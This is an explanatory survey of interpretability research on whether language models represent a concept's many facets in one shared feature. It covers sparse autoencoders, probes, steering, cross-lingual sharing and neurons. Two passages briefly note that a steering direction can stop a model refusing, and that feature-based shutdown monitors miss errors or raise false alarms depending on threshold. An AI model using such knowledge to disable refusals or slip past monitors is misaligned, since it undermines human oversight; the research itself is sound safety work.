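# Whether language models hold the many facets of a concept in one internal representation

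## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same thing can appear in that text in many forms. The Golden Gate Bridge appears under its name, as San Francisco's best-known landmark, as the orange bridge over the strait, and in hundreds of languages besides English. A model that also takes images receives pictures of it from many angles, in fog and in sun. The bridge also has attributes (a location, a colour, a history), and people mention it for different purposes, such as getting directions or writing a poem. These forms, attributes and purposes are all facets of one concept. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, ask whether a model has one internal representation for all these facets or separate ones.

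*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues from the training objective that a model that connects the different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge can predict the text that follows any of them better than a model that treats each description separately. By the same argument, a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only to the extent that the difference affects what comes next. This explains why training would favour gathering the facets of a concept in one shared representation, but whether training finds such a representation is an empirical question.

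The word "concept" has a broad meaning here. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and allows for concepts that no human word fits.

### Four readings of the claim

"Many facets in one representation" can mean at least four things.

1. Many appearances activate one feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. On this reading the English name, the Japanese name and a photograph of the bridge all activate the same feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024.
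2. One vector holds many attributes of a thing. Once the model has processed the bridge's name, a single list of numbers inside it carries the location, the colour and the type of structure, and later stages of the network can pick out whichever they need.
3. Variants of a concept are positions on one low-dimensional shape. The bridge is a poor example of this, and the days of the week are a better one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list studies that found days and months arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral.
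4. Different tasks draw on the same representation. Translating the bridge's name and saying which city it stands in would both use the same internal object. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence for a common format of this sort, in which one part of the network writes a result once and many other parts read it.

A model could satisfy any one of these and fail the rest. For example, it might have a feature that responds to every mention of the bridge in any language, but store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco elsewhere and recall it only when asked in English. Finding a multilingual feature therefore reveals little about where the model stores facts.

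### The rival picture

The opposite view is that the facets are separate pieces that merely produce consistent output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept and uses different ones in different contexts. "Entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind it.

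The main evidence from Kumar and colleagues comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image. Two of these networks produced the same symmetric skull. One evolved through a long open-ended search guided by people, and it acquired symmetry early and built the skull on top of it. The other learned the picture directly by standard gradient descent and built the left and right sides separately. For large models the evidence is behavioural and weaker. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew a man's hand with an extra thumb every time the researchers asked, but failed every time with an ape's hand. GPT-4o may have separate procedures for the two kinds of hand, but one shared notion of "extra thumb" combined with poor skill at drawing apes would give the same result. Kumar and colleagues note that such errors often disappear in later models, and that this could be because the pieces have merged or only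 because the training data now covers the gap.

A more direct test can use the criterion from *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which counts a hypothesis as unified when evidence for one part of it also supports the other parts. If a language model's representation of a concept is unified in this sense, learning something about the concept from English text should also improve the model's predictions about it in Swahili.

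Howe and Wingate (2026) measured this experimentally in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They made up to eight copies of a model's vocabulary and gave each its own token numbers, so that ordinary English text appeared in up to eight "languages" with identical statistics and no tokens in common. A model with 41.9 million parameters and eight copies needed five times as many training steps to reach a given level of accuracy as a model with one, although a learner that recognized the copies as equivalent would have been slowed very little. Models whose copies started with identical word vectors learned as fast as the single-vocabulary model, so a shared solution existed, but training from an ordinary random start did not find it. Adding translations between the copies mostly failed to help. Small models learned to translate almost perfectly but still represented the copies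 separately, except when there were eight of them.

The set-up is a deliberate worst case. Real languages share names, numerals and loanwords that help a model match them up, and the largest models tested had only about a billion parameters. With real languages, Howe and Wingate found partial sharing, and almost none early in training. Both pictures can also be true of the same model. Beckmann and Queloz, who defend the unifying view, accept that models run many different mechanisms in parallel, some of them crude.

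### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, a layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. If $h_0$ is a token's starting vector, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

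$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation vector. One can picture it as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

The attention part moves information between tokens. In "the Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Bridge" begins with a vector that would suit any bridge. Attention copies information from "Golden" and "Gate" into the residual stream of "Bridge", so the vector there can then represent this particular bridge. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a function that suppresses low values,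 and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Each number that comes out of the function is the activation of one neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The suppressing function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. The coordinates of the residual stream aren't special in this way, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. A search for concepts in the residual stream therefore has to consider directions at any angle to the axes.

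A model's vectors change across layers and tokens, which limits what "one representation" can mean. For example, the vector for "Bridge" at layer 10 differs from the vector at layer 40, and both differ from the vectors for the tokens that follow. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only once the researcher has specified the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the data.

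### Features as directions

Most of the research starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant baseline, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a vector of length 1), and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature for the given input.

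Take a space of only three dimensions with baseline $(1, 1, 1)$. Let the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the direction for French text be $(0, 0, 1)$. A French sentence about the bridge, with strengths 5 and 2, gives

$$(1,1,1) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2\,(0,0,1) = (4, 5, 3).$$

The same sentence in English gives $(4, 5, 1)$. Subtracting the baseline and taking the dot product with the bridge direction recovers the strength of the bridge feature, which is $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$ in both cases. In the linear picture, "many appearances, one feature" means that a later layer reading along the bridge direction gets the same value from both vectors, even though the vectors differ.

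The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. The circles and spirals count against the strong version. Lee and colleagues complain that hardly any result could refute the weak one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that researchers still have no agreed formulation of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reserves the word "linear" for features that add and scale, however many dimensions they have.

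### Superposition and interference

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model distinguishes more than 1,000 things. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents them with directions that are almost at right angles. For any fixed allowed deviation from a right angle, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

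The drawback is that features interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for lighthouses are 80 degrees apart. The cosine of 80 degrees is about 0.174, so when the bridge feature has strength 5 and the lighthouse feature is absent, the reading along the lighthouse direction is about $5 \times 0.174 \approx 0.87$. The network can remove this false reading by subtracting 1 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which reduces a real lighthouse reading of 5 to 4. But if the bridge and lighthouse features are both present at strength 5, each raises the other's reading to 5.87 before the subtraction, and no threshold can remove the extra 0.87.

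Such collisions matter little if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a hundred will coincide on about one token in ten thousand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, no longer all at right angles. A purely linear network, which could not filter out small false readings, never did this.

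*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storing a feature and being able to read it as separate assumptions. It proves a quantitative gap between the number of features a network can store for an arbitrary decoder and the number it can store if the next layer must read each one linearly. Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models, though most methods assume it.

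### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in this way, nobody can find them by inspecting neurons one at a time. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, collect the activation vectors at one layer, and train the SAE on those. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary,

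$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, the same sum as in the linear picture. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the strength of each active feature, which pushes most strengths to zero. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. A feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 then adds 10 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces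 the squared error by more than 10.

They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million dictionary entries. On a typical token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

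Training an SAE does not label its entries, so researchers, or another language model, look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and propose a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The entry is part of the SAE, and showing that the language model itself uses the entry's direction takes further work.

### Probes and interventions

A probe tests only whether a model's activation vectors contain a particular piece of information. For example, a researcher might collect vectors from several thousand texts, half of them about the bridge, and fit a classifier to separate the two halves. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the vectors contain information about whether a text concerns the bridge. The classifier has to be simple, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, because a powerful one could compute the answer from the raw words, and its success would then not show how the model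 organises them.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The model did represent the board, but it encoded each piece by owner rather than by color.

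Even an excellent probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They can patch in a vector from a different run, erase a direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction. The results often disagree with those from probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that erased the information a probe had found and measured the effect on behaviour. The probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches both ways in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle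 layers, patching flipped the answer although probes recovered little.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out when probing and steering should agree. They start from pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and ask whether all such differences point in the same direction. If they do, that direction also serves as a probe, and with a suitable way of measuring angles it corresponds to a direction for steering. The proof covers only the model's last layer, but much of the work on concepts concerns the middle layers.

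A serious limitation of interventions is that even a successful one does not show whether a model has one representation of a concept or several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. The model may also have other, undetected representations of refusal that have the same effect.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Two measures describe how well a feature matches a concept. Anthropic defines specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity as the likelihood that the feature is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians call these precision and recall, and in medicine "specificity" means something else.) Suppose a collection of text has 1,000 snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that is active on 100 of them and on nothing else has perfect specificity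 but only 10% sensitivity.

Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature would see the bridge every time, miss the other 900 snippets, and might conclude that the model has one feature for the bridge. But a second feature might cover the bridge in travel writing and a third might cover it in engineering texts, which would be much closer to the rival picture. Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because a researcher only has to check the texts that activate the feature. To measure sensitivity, a researcher must find texts about the concept without relying on the feature, which usually means first writing a description of what the feature stands for. If the description is slightly inaccurate, the score will be too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoids the description by testing whether a feature also activates on new texts that resemble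 the ones known to activate it.

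## One feature for many appearances of the same thing

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for a single representation of many appearances is feature 34M/31164353, from the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The English texts that activate it most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. One describes the park next to the bridge, another compares a different bridge's colour to that of the Golden Gate, and a third is a dialogue about the fort underneath.

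As a basic check of sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues also tested texts chosen without looking at the feature. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in parentheses. In every case the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. Most of these sentences share no letters with the English name, so the feature can't simply be matching a string. But they are easy cases, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article gives the bridge's full name and location. Later experiments showed that features of this kind fail to activate on most instances of their concept.

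The feature also activates on pictures of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the SAE trained only on activations from text, so it could not have learned to group pictures of the bridge with words about it. Since the same feature responds to both, Claude 3 Sonnet must already represent them along a similar direction.

### What the weak activations are about

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations of the feature and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well each text matched the label. A grade of 0 meant the text had nothing to do with the bridge, and 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the activating words. Strong activations consistently got high grades. Grades fell as activations weakened, and some of the weaker activations came from text about other San Francisco landmarks, or similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

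Weak activations are much more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues from the same graph that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security. The median activation is graded "irrelevant", and the author roughly estimates that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough for the name to fit.

The graded data support the post if every activation counts equally. Templeton and colleagues don't dispute the low grades, but they argue that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. A commenter on the post suggested weighting each activation by its strength, which can change the result a lot. In an invented case with 100 activations, 90 are at 5% of the maximum and concern other things, while 10 are at 60% and concern the bridge. The bridge then accounts for 10% of the activations by count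 but 57% by total strength (6.0 out of 10.5).

Whether the name misdescribes the feature depends on why the weak activations occur. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength might measure how close a text is to a central example, so that the bridge gets a high value and another San Francisco landmark gets a low one. In that case the direction represents something broader than the bridge. Or the weak activations might be interference from overlapping directions, which later layers could filter out. They observed that setting weak activations to zero hardly worsened the SAE's reconstructions, which fits the interference explanation a little better. Weak activations on related landmarks are consistent with both explanations, because features with related meanings tend to have similar directions and would therefore interfere with each other.

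The weak activations matter if someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. The post's example is a monitor that shuts a system down whenever a "code error" feature activates. With a low threshold it would produce constant false alarms, and with a high one it would miss real errors.

### Steering with the feature

Templeton and colleagues then intervened by clamping the feature, which means holding its strength at a fixed value $\alpha$ whatever the input. In the notation of the linear picture, this changes the activation vector $x$ to

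$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i .$$

For the bridge feature, they set $\alpha$ to ten times the highest value they had observed. If that maximum were 5 and the text were unrelated to the bridge, the intervention would add the bridge direction with a strength of 50.

Claude 3 Sonnet normally says it has no physical form when asked. With the feature clamped, the answer that Beckmann and Queloz quote begins "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and mentions the orange colour, the towers and the suspension cables. Anthropic put a model steered this way online for 24 hours as a public demonstration, under the name Golden Gate Claude.

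The researchers had chosen the label only from texts that activate the feature, and the intervention worked in conversations where the feature would otherwise have been inactive. The match between label and effect is therefore good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge. The experiment doesn't answer the objection about weak activations, because a value ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range.

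Two features for computer code are in some ways more impressive, because each activates on inputs that have little in common on the surface. The first activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and also on division by zero and invalid inputs to a function, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. They suspect that other features cover other kinds of error. The second feature activates on the name of a function that adds numbers, even if that function only calls another function that does the adding. Clamping this feature on a program that multiplied 1 by 2 changed the model's answer from 2 to 3.

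### The semantic hub hypothesis

Studying individual features doesn't show how general the sharing is. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whole activation vectors in several models and for several kinds of input. It proposes that a model maps different languages, code, images and sound into one shared space in its middle layers, processes them there, and converts the result back into the required form near the end. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain integrates information from vision, hearing and other senses.

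Similarity between two vectors in a high-dimensional space is hard to interpret by itself, so Wu and colleagues made a relative comparison. If $h(\cdot)$ is the activation vector at the end of a sentence, the hypothesis predicts

$$\text{sim}\big(h(\text{English}),\, h(\text{its Chinese translation})\big) > \text{sim}\big(h(\text{English}),\, h(\text{unrelated Chinese})\big),$$

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. On 5,260 pairs of professionally translated sentences, the similarity of translations rose above 0.8 in the middle layers. Unrelated sentences also scored high, and the advantage of real translations was about 0.25 at most. For images and their captions, and for sounds and their labels, the advantage was only a few hundredths.

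A second test used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for choosing the next token to a vector from a middle layer, to estimate which word that vector is closest to. When Llama-3, trained mostly on English, read Chinese text, its vectors from layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no dominant language in its middle layers, although translations still had similar vectors there. So the shared space doesn't have to be English, though it often appears to be.

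The logit lens gave similar results for code and images. At the commas in Python lists, the representations in Llama-2's middle layers were closest to the English word "and", which would join the items of a list in a sentence. When LLaVA, a model for images and text, processed patches of a single colour, in some layers the closest word in its entire vocabulary was the name of that colour more than 20% of the time.

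These comparisons are limited as evidence for shared concepts because their baseline is an unrelated sentence, and a vector that represented only the general topic would beat that baseline. A model could pass this test for a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge without distinguishing that bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge.

Wu and colleagues also intervened with English words on inputs of other kinds. The results were uneven:

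- In Chameleon, another model for images and text, they replaced the vectors for one of two colours in a picture with a vector built from the English name of a third colour. In the best layers, the model then reported the new colour and the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of cases. Requiring both answers ruled out the possibility that the word had merely made the model more likely to repeat it.
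- In Python, adding the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" made Llama-2 write a function call with two arguments instead of one in up to 67% of cases.
- Adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad" to Llama-3 raised the average sentiment of its Spanish text from 0.143 to 0.159. The equivalent Spanish words raised it to 0.175. For Chinese text the English words had almost no positive effect (0.178 to 0.179), and the Chinese words lowered the score to 0.153.

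Most of the sentiment changes from steering across languages are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, although Wu and colleagues describe this steering as consistently successful. The colour and code experiments are therefore much better evidence that models use the shared space.

### Shared circuits and model size

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the features Claude 3.5 Haiku used, from prompt to answer, when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation made of 30 million sparse features and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer.

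Some features represented smallness, others the request for an opposite, and others the language of the prompt. The first two groups activated features for largeness, and the language features then helped select "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Of 27 features the researchers classified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were among the most influential features for all three, so the model used partly different combinations even for this simple question.

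Lindsey and colleagues could change the operation, the concept and the language separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features in the French and Chinese prompts with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat gave the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. This is stronger evidence for shared representations than similar activation, because features taken from English worked in the other languages. However, the synonym features needed about four times their normal strength to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times. They also chose examples in which their method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

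To find out how common such sharing is, they translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the features active in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. For example, if each version activated 100 features and 40 were the same, the overlap would be 40 out of 160, or 25%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to particular languages, and sharing was greatest in the middle layers.

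Sharing between languages also increased with model size. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which use different writing systems. English still had an advantage, in that the features for largeness had stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages depended more on additional features for saying a word in that language.

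Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found highly similar features across languages, followed by language-specific processing near the output. Models therefore seem to share features across real languages much more readily than across the artificial copies of English in Howe and Wingate's experiments.

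How many features languages share depends on the concept. *A Universal Vibe* (2026) compares the 100 features most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At one layer, 10 features were on all three lists, 30 were on two, and 210 were on only one. Ten is far more than chance would produce, but only a tenth of each list. Slang may be an unusually hard case, because informal speech works differently in different languages. Even within one language, writing in Latin letters instead of the usual script activates a largely different set of language-associated features, according to a finding cited in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026).

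### Eyes in words, typed characters and drawing code

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar at Anthropic tested appearances that differ even more than translations do. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku faces drawn in ASCII art, which builds a picture out of typed characters, and in SVG, a code that describes a picture as a list of shapes. They removed every comment that could reveal what the picture showed. A feature that activated on descriptions of eyes in several languages also activated on the eyes in both formats, which were @ signs in the ASCII art and small circles in the SVG code.

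The feature's activation depends on the preceding context. An @ sign activates it after two lines of text that outline the top of a head, but not by itself. In SVG, the circle for the face has to come before the eyes. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face in the code, the feature stopped activating, although the finished picture would have contained the same shapes. A language model processes text from beginning to end, so when it reaches the circles, nothing before them indicates that they are eyes.

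The same dependence on context causes mistakes. In the code for a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths activated on the curves of the mouth. After the researchers moved those curves away from the eyes, the feature activated most strongly on the dog's red collar.

Steering also worked for pictures. Turning down a "smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model draw a frowning face, and an intermediate setting gave a straight mouth. This feature activates just before the model would write the word "smile". Such features were more effective for steering than features that activate when a smile is already in the input. So even when words and drawings share a feature, recognizing a smile and producing one may depend on different features. Anthropic presents these experiments as preliminary.

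### Facts that do not cross between languages

Even in models with shared features, a fact learned in English is often unavailable in other languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that four models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, gave inconsistent answers to the same factual questions asked in different languages.

A model may learn the same fact separately in each language, so inconsistent answers alone don't show how much knowledge transfers between languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues controlled for this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) by editing the training data. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed information about the subjects of 500 facts. They tested each fact, such as Albert Einstein's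 death in Princeton, by checking whether the model gave the true statement a higher probability than four plausible false ones. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, for facts the model got right in English | Correct in Persian, for facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full text | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| No sentences naming both subject and answer | 48.9% | 30.1% |
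| No sentences naming the subject | 39.9% | 24.4% |

The last row is the best measure of transfer from English. Learning a fact in English raised accuracy in Persian from 24.4% to 39.9%, so some knowledge transferred, but accuracy was still far below the 59.7% that the model reached when it also had Persian text about the subjects. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference. Transfer was minimal for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text and reached about 50% for the most common ones.

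The model in the last row had never read the subject's name in Persian, so it might have had a good representation of Einstein but failed to connect the Persian spelling to it. Oji and colleagues put the names back in sentences that gave no relevant facts, but overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that repeating these sentences may have given the model a shallow representation of the name specific to Persian. The model was also small, and the increase in sharing that Lindsey and colleagues found suggests that a larger one might do better.

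*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) distinguishes two points where recall can fail even if languages share the middle of the model. The model may fail to map a name into the shared space, or it may retrieve the answer there but fail to output it in the right language.

There is evidence for the first kind of failure in much larger models. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models on obscure facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages. After they allowed for question difficulty and each model's reading ability, accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the source of the fact. Whether the languages were related made no significant difference. The researchers then supplied the key name in its original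 language at the start of the model's reasoning. For Qwen3-235B, this reduced the accuracy gap between same-script and different-script questions from 6.6 points to 4.1. Trouble recognizing names therefore explains part of this model's gap, but more than half remained.

*PolyFact* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. When the correct answer to a question in Spanish was "Londres", the English form "London" ranked high in the model's later layers while "Londres" stayed low. Further training that rewarded consistent answers across languages moved "Londres" ahead of "London". The model had already retrieved the right city, so a wrong answer in Spanish was not evidence that it stores facts separately for Spanish. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) finds a related effect without further training. All the models it evaluates recall more facts when they can try a question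 in other languages.

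## Single neurons that respond to several aspects of a concept

Researchers had to train a second network to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Neurons are already part of the model, so if a single neuron responded to the many facets of a concept, researchers could study it directly.

Some cells in the human brain respond to several aspects of a concept. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. While the patients looked at pictures of famous people and places, one cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in a Catwoman mask, and also to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists call cells like this one "concept cells".

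In 2021, Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and named them multimodal neurons. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". It also responded to ordinary spiders.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Many other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a neuron in another image classifier, ResNet50, that was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars.

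The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so features have to share. Those that share a neuron would usually be ones that rarely occur together, such as lipstick and wild boars. The grouping would then be close to arbitrary, and studying a neuron would reveal little about how the model organises its concepts.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, where he notes that a network may have no more features than neurons and still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, in a network with two neurons, the direction for cats could be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the direction for cars $(0.8, -0.6)$. These directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition,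 but the first neuron responds to both cats and cars.

Neurons in language models scored poorly in early interpretability ratings. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that Anthropic researchers in 2023 rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list two more reasons why the field moved away from studying single neurons: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and a single fact seemed to depend on many neurons.

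Some researchers kept studying neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists earlier results, including the discovery of neurons that detect particular tokens or short phrases and others that regulate how confident the model's predictions are. A neuron that regulates confidence may have a clear function without representing any concept in the text.

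### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

The neurons in most current open models are slightly more complicated than the simple kind, which passes one number through a suppressing function. A gated neuron takes two readings of the token's vector $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{down}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{down}}$ is a fixed vector learned during training.

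If the gate reading is 4 and the "up" reading is 2, SiLU turns the 4 into about 3.93, so the activation is about 7.9. If the up reading is $-2$ instead, the activation is about $-7.9$. If the gate reading is $-4$ and the up reading is 2, the activation is only about $-0.14$, and the neuron adds almost nothing. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the up reading determines the sign.

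A neuron adds $w_{\text{down}}$ when its activation is positive and the opposite vector when its activation is negative, and these two vectors can promote entirely different words. Someone who pools positive and negative activations will often find two unrelated meanings in one neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) therefore describes them separately. Cammarata calls the two signs the poles of a neuron and counts poles instead of neurons.

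### The case that neurons are clean

Early in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

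He attributes most of the apparent mixing that remains to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs close to those it already covers, and then to inputs close to the new ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined a spelling pattern and a phrase at random.

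This neuron is mixed evidence that a single neuron can represent several facets of a concept. It responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", which are two forms of the same thing. But the spelling pattern is not a facet of home improvement. Small steps can connect inputs that share no concept, so a neuron's history can make sense even if the neuron doesn't represent one concept in many forms.

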